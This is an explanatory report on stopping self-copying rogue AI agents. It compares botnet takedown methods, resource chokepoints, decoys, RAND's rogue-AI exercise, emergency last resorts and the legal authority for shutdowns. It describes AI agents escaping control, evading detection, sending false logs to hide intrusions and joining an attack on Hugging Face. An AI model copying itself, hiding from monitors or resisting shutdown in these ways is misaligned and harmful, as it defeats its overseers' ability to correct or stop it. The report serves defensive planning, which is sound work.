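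Even a perfect sinkhole would achieve less against an AI worm than it did against Sality. A Sality machine that lost its peers received no new orders, but an isolated copy of an AI worm would still have a model and could go on attacking. Poisoning would mainly cut off weak machines that rely on a GPU elsewhere. It would also stop copies from sharing passwords and let defenders count the copies and warn the machines' owners.

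Remote removal worked on Emotet and Qakbot because police could use the malware's own update channels. An AI worm might have no removal command. Guan and colleagues built features into their worm to contain its spread, but a criminal would have less reason to. Defenders would probably have to use device makers' and software companies' channels, such as automatic updates.

A cleanup program would have the advantage of being able to search for the worm's copy of an open-weight model, which is a large, publicly available file. Finding the file would not prove infection, though, because legitimate users keep the same file on their computers.

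Defenders would also have to decide when it was safe to stop. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. He warns that if defenders lift containment before neutralisation, inactive copies on scattered devices could start the incident again. The paper is a planning framework and reports no experiments, but Coreflood, which started again whenever somebody restarted an infected computer, is a small precedent.

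Cutting off hosting should work well against agents on rented servers, because the hosting company can switch off the machine without the agent's cooperation. McColo could also be cut off without cooperation, and its disconnection sharply reduced global spam for a few months. Against an agent on hacked machines, the nearest equivalent is for internet providers to disconnect infected customers one at a time, which is much slower.

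Patching stopped older worms because every copy used the same few flaws. Guan and colleagues' worm correctly identified an average of 31 vulnerabilities on its 33-machine network, so fixing one would have closed only one of its routes. It also used newly published flaws, which leaves less time to install patches. When WannaCry appeared, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for about two months, but many machines were still vulnerable.

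Patching would still slow such a worm down, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own software to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker arrives. Their tests support using it to find weaknesses, but using it to fix them is still a proposal. They also recommend dividing networks into isolated parts and requiring machines to prove their identity for each connection. These measures may work better than filters against an AI worm because they can block a connection without first detecting an attack, but their effect on such a worm is untested.

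### What could replace the control server as a target?

Even an agent with its own weights has needs that defenders might target instead of its communications. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, installing them on new hardware and persisting there. Gruetzemacher lists physical requirements, including data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He argues that an AI system operating on a global scale would need all of them, though some might be enough for it to survive locally.

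Defenders could act soonest on agents' need for chips, electricity, network traffic, credentials and payment. Smaller models would not eliminate any of these needs, but they would let agents move from data centres, where staff measure power, traffic and spending, to homes, where hardly anyone does.

**Chips.** The largest model in Palisade's experiments needs high-end GPUs. Most of these are in data centres, whose owners could check for unexplained use and disconnect the machines involved. If a worm could instead run on a group of TV boxes, as the model in Zhou and Freeman's test did, defenders would also have to watch household devices, and controls on the sale of advanced chips would have no effect on boxes that people already own.

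**Electricity.** A high-end data-centre GPU can draw about 700 watts, so a power meter can reveal that a supposedly idle server is in use. A TV box uses only a few watts, and its owner would probably not notice any increase. A power company also could not cut off the infected boxes without cutting off the households that use them. Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power systems in his most severe class of responses, partly because it could stop life-support equipment. Cutting power is therefore a poor substitute for seizing a server, except within a single building or data centre.

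Smaller models would be harder to detect from their network traffic. A nine-billion-parameter model that needed as much space per parameter as Palisade's largest would take up about 9 gigabytes, less than many video games. It would cross a 100-megabit-per-second connection in 12 minutes, while Palisade's largest would take more than two and a half hours. A company could still restrict transfers of that size between machines that have no reason to exchange so much data, but an internet provider could hardly investigate every one.

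**Credentials** are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into a machine or an online account. A company can reset its passwords and cancel its keys quickly. Copies of Guan and colleagues' worm shared the passwords they found, so a reset could close several routes at once. Smaller models reduce an agent's need for credentials less than its other needs, since it has to get into a machine whatever the size of its model. But they would let an agent run on cheap devices with default passwords or none, so it would have less need for accounts on well-protected GPU servers.

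**Payment.** At Palisade's prices of $5 to $8 an hour, renting hardware for one copy of its largest model would cost roughly $3,700 to $5,800 a month, and a thousand copies would cost millions a month. Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 over about eight years, enough to rent hardware for one copy for two to three and a half years. An agent on rented hardware would therefore need a steady income, and freezing its accounts could stop it from growing even if it kept some of the money.

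A model that fits on one GPU would cut the rent to between $700 and $1,500 a month, and running it on hacked devices would eliminate the rent. Freezing money hurt botnet operators because they worked for profit. It might still discourage a criminal who released an AI worm, but it would have almost no effect on the worm's copies.

These targets are most useful until small models can spread unaided. Defenders could start now with low-cost measures, such as checking for unexplained GPU use.

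### Detecting and trapping agents

All of these methods require defenders to notice the agent. Security software often detects malware using signatures, patterns that identify known malware or its behaviour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect signatures for attacking agents to be harder to find and to go out of date sooner, because agents can write new code and vary their behaviour. Agents may also look like the legitimate AI tools that companies now run on their networks.

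There is little evidence yet about what would work instead. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say knowledge of how these agents behave is "almost entirely lacking". The parts of a worm that change least, such as the harness and the weights file, seem the best places to look for signatures, but this is conjecture.

One of their proposals is to give honest agents a verifiable identity. An agent contacting a power company, for example, would present a credential that the company could check and log. A hostile agent might have no valid credential, so defenders could examine unidentified traffic more closely. This might work for power and water companies, which can decide which agents to admit. It would be harder on the open internet, where, as Reid and colleagues note, no central authority governs the agents.

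Another proposal is to build decoy systems, called honeypots, aimed at AI agents. A decoy looks like a useful target but has no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to break in is suspicious. Decoys have a good record against older malware. SRI's monitoring network recorded Conficker's sudden growth within hours, and Vu and colleagues used two networks of decoy servers to help measure booter attacks.

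Decoys might be especially useful against an agent that attacks many unfamiliar machines. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of possible targets are decoys and that an agent picks targets at random without being able to tell them apart. After $n$ attempts, the chance that it has attacked at least one decoy is

$$
1 - (1-h)^n .
$$

With one decoy for every hundred machines, which a large company could afford, the chance of an alarm would reach 50% after 69 attacks. If 37% of attacks succeeded, as Import AI estimated for Guan and colleagues' worm, the agent would have captured about 25 machines by then. With one decoy per million machines, which is more realistic for the whole internet, the chance of an alarm would reach 50% after about 690,000 attacks.

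An agent attacking thousands of networks could set off far more alarms than people can read, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort them. They also want governments to fund research on decoys for agents, and want existing decoy operators to start recording agent activity. These would be sensible first steps, because the records would show which signatures and decoys work on real attackers.

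People who have studied the same experiment disagree about how much monitoring would help. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, who thinks we are quickly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results would be much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

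O'Reilly is probably right about well-run company networks, but his argument doesn't extend to home devices.

### The methods compared

In this table, "tested" means somebody has used the method on an AI agent, and "conjecture" means an inference from botnets or from how agents are built.

| Method | Dependence it exploits | Likely effect if a company runs the model | Likely effect if the agent carries its weights |
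|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting off the model | Access to the company's servers | Strong, until the agent's user finds another model (tested) | None, because no company runs the model |
| Seizing domains and servers | Orders or services from a central place | Moderate: disrupts the agent's other infrastructure (conjecture) | Weak, unless copies share GPU machines or a download site (conjecture) |
| Sinkholing | Predictable addresses that machines contact | Useful against ordinary malware the agent has installed (conjecture) | Mainly a way to count copies and warn owners (conjecture) |
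| Poisoning peer lists | Fixed rules for choosing contacts | Seldom needed if the model is shut off (conjecture) | Could cut off machines that borrow a GPU, but not copies with their own model (conjecture) |
| Remote removal | A working channel into each machine | Useful for cleaning up afterwards (conjecture) | Strong where automatic updates still work, with reinfection likely elsewhere (conjecture) |
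| Cutting off hosting | Rented computers | Strong if the agent's software runs on rented servers (conjecture) | Strong on rented servers, weak on hacked machines (conjecture) |
| Freezing money | Payments for models or computers | Moderate: makes new accounts harder to buy (conjecture) | Moderate on rented hardware, close to none on hacked devices (conjecture) |
| Patching | Unfixed flaws | Slows the agent (conjecture) | Slows the agent, but one patch is unlikely to stop it (conjecture) |
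| Decoys | The need to attack unfamiliar machines | Early warning that could prompt a shutoff (conjecture) | Early warning, mainly on company networks (conjecture) |

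## Who would run a coalition against hostile AI agents, and with what powers?

Almost every takedown method needs help from organisations that don't answer to one another, such as registries, hosting companies and police forces, so somebody has to persuade or compel them to act. Volunteers did this against Conficker, Microsoft has done it through the courts, and police have done it in operations coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency.

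| | Volunteers | A company in court | Police with private partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Conficker | Waledac, Trickbot | Emotet, Sality |
| Who could decide | Each member, for its own systems only | Microsoft chose the target, and a judge could compel companies within reach | Police and prosecutors in each country, often with a judge's approval |
| Who paid | Members and their employers, while registries gave up fees | Microsoft and its partners | Taxpayers, while security companies contributed staff and data |
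| Who ran the sinkholes | Members | Microsoft | Police or a security company |
| Who was left to help victims | Nobody in particular | Internet providers and national response teams | Internet providers, national response teams and nonprofits such as Shadowserver |

The volunteers organised quickly but could not force a registry to cooperate. A court can force companies to act, but only within its jurisdiction. Police can also search, seize and arrest, but each force's powers end at its border, and Europol cannot give orders to national forces.

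No coalition had both the duty and the power to finish the cleanup. The work was left to internet providers and the machines' owners, who often had little reason to do it. With self-copying agents, any machine left uncleaned could restart the outbreak.

It is also unclear who would act against an agent early, while defenders could still remove every copy. Microsoft sues over malware that harms Microsoft and its customers. Kepner and colleagues point out that governments give little priority to botnets that aren't involved in significant fraud or wiretapping. An agent that had so far only copied itself might not prompt a Microsoft lawsuit or be a priority for governments.

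### Would greater resources be enough?

Governments and technology companies have far more money, staff and computing power than a rogue agent could easily steal. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, describes this as a possible advantage for defenders. A rogue AI might have to seize computing power one device at a time, while an AI built to hunt it could have whole data centres to itself.

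Defenders had a similar advantage over botnet operators but did not win quickly. Sality's operator had far less money than CrowdStrike or the FBI, yet the botnet survived for 23 years. National cleanup centres did not visibly speed up Conficker's decline.

Defenders lacked permission to use their resources on other people's machines. Kepner and colleagues estimate that a thousand servers, about 1% of a typical very large data centre, could process ten times North America's non-video internet traffic, which would be enough to look for botnets in their early stages. They acknowledge that such monitoring raises concerns about privacy and warrantless surveillance, which their technical analysis does not settle.

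Resources did help once defenders had legal authority. Microsoft's paid staff could get new Trickbot servers disabled within hours because a court had already approved the operation.

Defenders with their own AI agents might do better than this record suggests. AI could analyse malware, trace servers and prepare applications to courts in many countries at once, which would ease the shortage of skilled people. It might also find ways into captured machines that human analysts would miss.

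The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 partly supports this hope. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an investigation that found about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicating with one another, of which 700 joined the attack. Earlier accounts had described a single AI system. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attacking agents without knowing where they came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later.

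Hugging Face needed nobody's permission because it was defending its own network. A coalition trying to clean millions of devices would need many approvals, including from judges and foreign governments, and AI does not speed up their decisions. The FBI's Qakbot operation began four days after the warrant application. In that time, a worm that doubled every three days would grow to $2^{4/3}$, or about 2.5, times its original size. If AI cut the technical work to minutes, most of the remaining delay would be waiting for permission.

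Perez's study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm partly supports this emphasis on authority. In 632 of them, a stop was possible but something necessary was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126. But technology was what was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving AI systems that acted with limited supervision.

That reversal is a reason not to treat law as the only problem, but it is weak evidence about self-copying software, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots. The overall result also depends on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, which some readers would dispute.

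### What officials chose in RAND's exercise

RAND tested how the U.S. government might respond to a much larger attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each lasted two hours, with 11 to 14 people playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

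The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried it out. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate.

Before they knew this, participants could not agree on a response without first deciding whom to blame. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

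Participants did identify some steps that made sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

After learning about the agents, participants in every run wanted to attack them but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted to set up a private channel for it before a crisis. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, has since proposed similar channels, modelled on the Cold War "red phones".

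Participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also had no way to shut down only the dangerous machines and would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. ICANN had faced a smaller version of this problem when it needed the registries' help during the Conficker outbreak.

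They also wanted a team that could quickly analyse a captured AI model, but noted that most people with those skills worked for private companies. In one run, participants realised that the agents might have compromised the phone and data networks that officials would need to organise a response.

Participants also disagreed about help from the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy infected machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

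Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were judging a scenario in which the agents had already spread worldwide. The exercise also did not test whether any of their choices would have worked. Their list of missing tools is more useful, because people with government experience were describing gaps in institutions they knew.

### Three last resorts

Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined how the United States could act alone, quickly and worldwide if a rogue AI threatened the survival of the government or humanity. He considered an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI built to fight the rogue AI.

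A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics below. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce roughly 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, so large data centres may be among the better-protected targets. The power grid that everyone depends on could suffer severe damage.

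One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

$$
\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150
$$

explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake them for the start of a war and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and the risk of nuclear war alone is a strong reason to agree.

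An internet shutdown would try to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these providers are outside the United States.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them are based in the United States. Many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses.
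- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

All three would disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

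Partial disruption could still be worthwhile against a slow worm. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, argues that containment does not require a complete shutdown, although the AI would probably go on spreading. But cutting cables is much cruder than filtering out a worm's traffic. It would also stop legitimate traffic, and the worm could still attack machines within each country.

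Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built or tested them for this purpose. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

Hunter AIs and digital vermin would both have to break into computers and adapt to a capable opponent. Vermeer warns that a hunter independent enough to win might be impossible to control, and that adequate safeguards might make it lose. Digital vermin could carry a stop command, but the rogue AI might discover the command and use it to stop them.

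These tools would also make the dispute over consent much worse. A hunter that spread by itself would enter machines in many countries before anyone could ask their owners or governments. Vermeer does not resolve who could authorise that, but concludes that countries should plan a joint response before a crisis, since acting alone at short notice is risky and likely to fail.

### Who can order a shutdown?

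Most of the 2026 proposals cover less drastic steps and who would take them. In May, Gruetzemacher proposed separate procedures for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control. Accidents, such as many agents overloading a shared system, would trigger automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI resisted control, officials would escalate in steps, each requiring more senior approval, and would lift each measure only after confirming that it was safe to do so.

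Circuit breakers are the easier part to set up now because they resemble safeguards that markets and power grids already use. But responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an opponent. Participants in RAND's exercise could not tell whether the attacker was an AI.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, set out who in the United States would have to act at each stage:

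| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
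| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet providers and exchange points | Many companies must act, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut the power both quickly and lawfully. In their example, a company adapts an agent from another firm's model and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and sends the company false logs, so the company believes that nothing is wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the agent.

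Their analysis covers an agent that is in a known location and cannot quickly move elsewhere. They accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if the agent can start up on other computers faster than officials can issue an order. Cutting power is therefore a possible response to an escaped agent that is still in its first data centre, but a poor response to a worm on home devices.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reaches a similar conclusion about divided control, stressing that each possible switch may belong to a different organisation. Before giving an order, officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and contact whoever could carry it out. Stopping an agent that escaped without its developer's knowledge might require several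 such measures at once.

Reid and colleagues also found that agents working across organisations can fail in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. Control was also divided in the Conficker coalition, which only partly overcame the problem through persuasion.

### Which governments have taken on the job?

As of October 2026, no government appears to have given one body clear responsibility for stopping an agent running across many organisations. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or service, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart.

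Three of the seven apply to a running AI system: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and Vietnam's AI law. The EU requires companies to be able to halt high-risk systems, but it relies on the company using the system and the people overseeing it to do so. Public authorities cannot use the halting mechanism. No such company is in charge of an agent that has escaped onto strangers' computers.

The U.S. government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, without a law designed for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to act. The government relied on export controls but did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Anthropic had restored access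 by 1 July.

The episode shows that the US government can stop a closed model within hours when one company controls it. That power doesn't extend to copies of an open-weight model on hacked machines. Feldgoise and colleagues link to a California executive order and to bills in Congress that would advance AI kill switches. Congress had passed no such law when Perez wrote in October.

China may have a better foundation for coordinating agencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes extending the national emergency system, which China has developed since the early 2000s, to AI disasters. The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, has called for the government's crisis framework to cover AI explicitly and for a plan that includes AI companies and data centre operators. These are proposals and don't show that either government has accepted the duty.

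Britain considered an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems and rejected it. According to Computer Weekly, the proposal would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. In September 2026 the government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*.

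Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) cites the BBC on the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. That is a good objection to a national ban on a model, but a weaker one to a power over computers in Britain, because copies running in British data centres could attack people anywhere. The Dutch botnet operation in June showed how much one country can do when the servers are on its territory.
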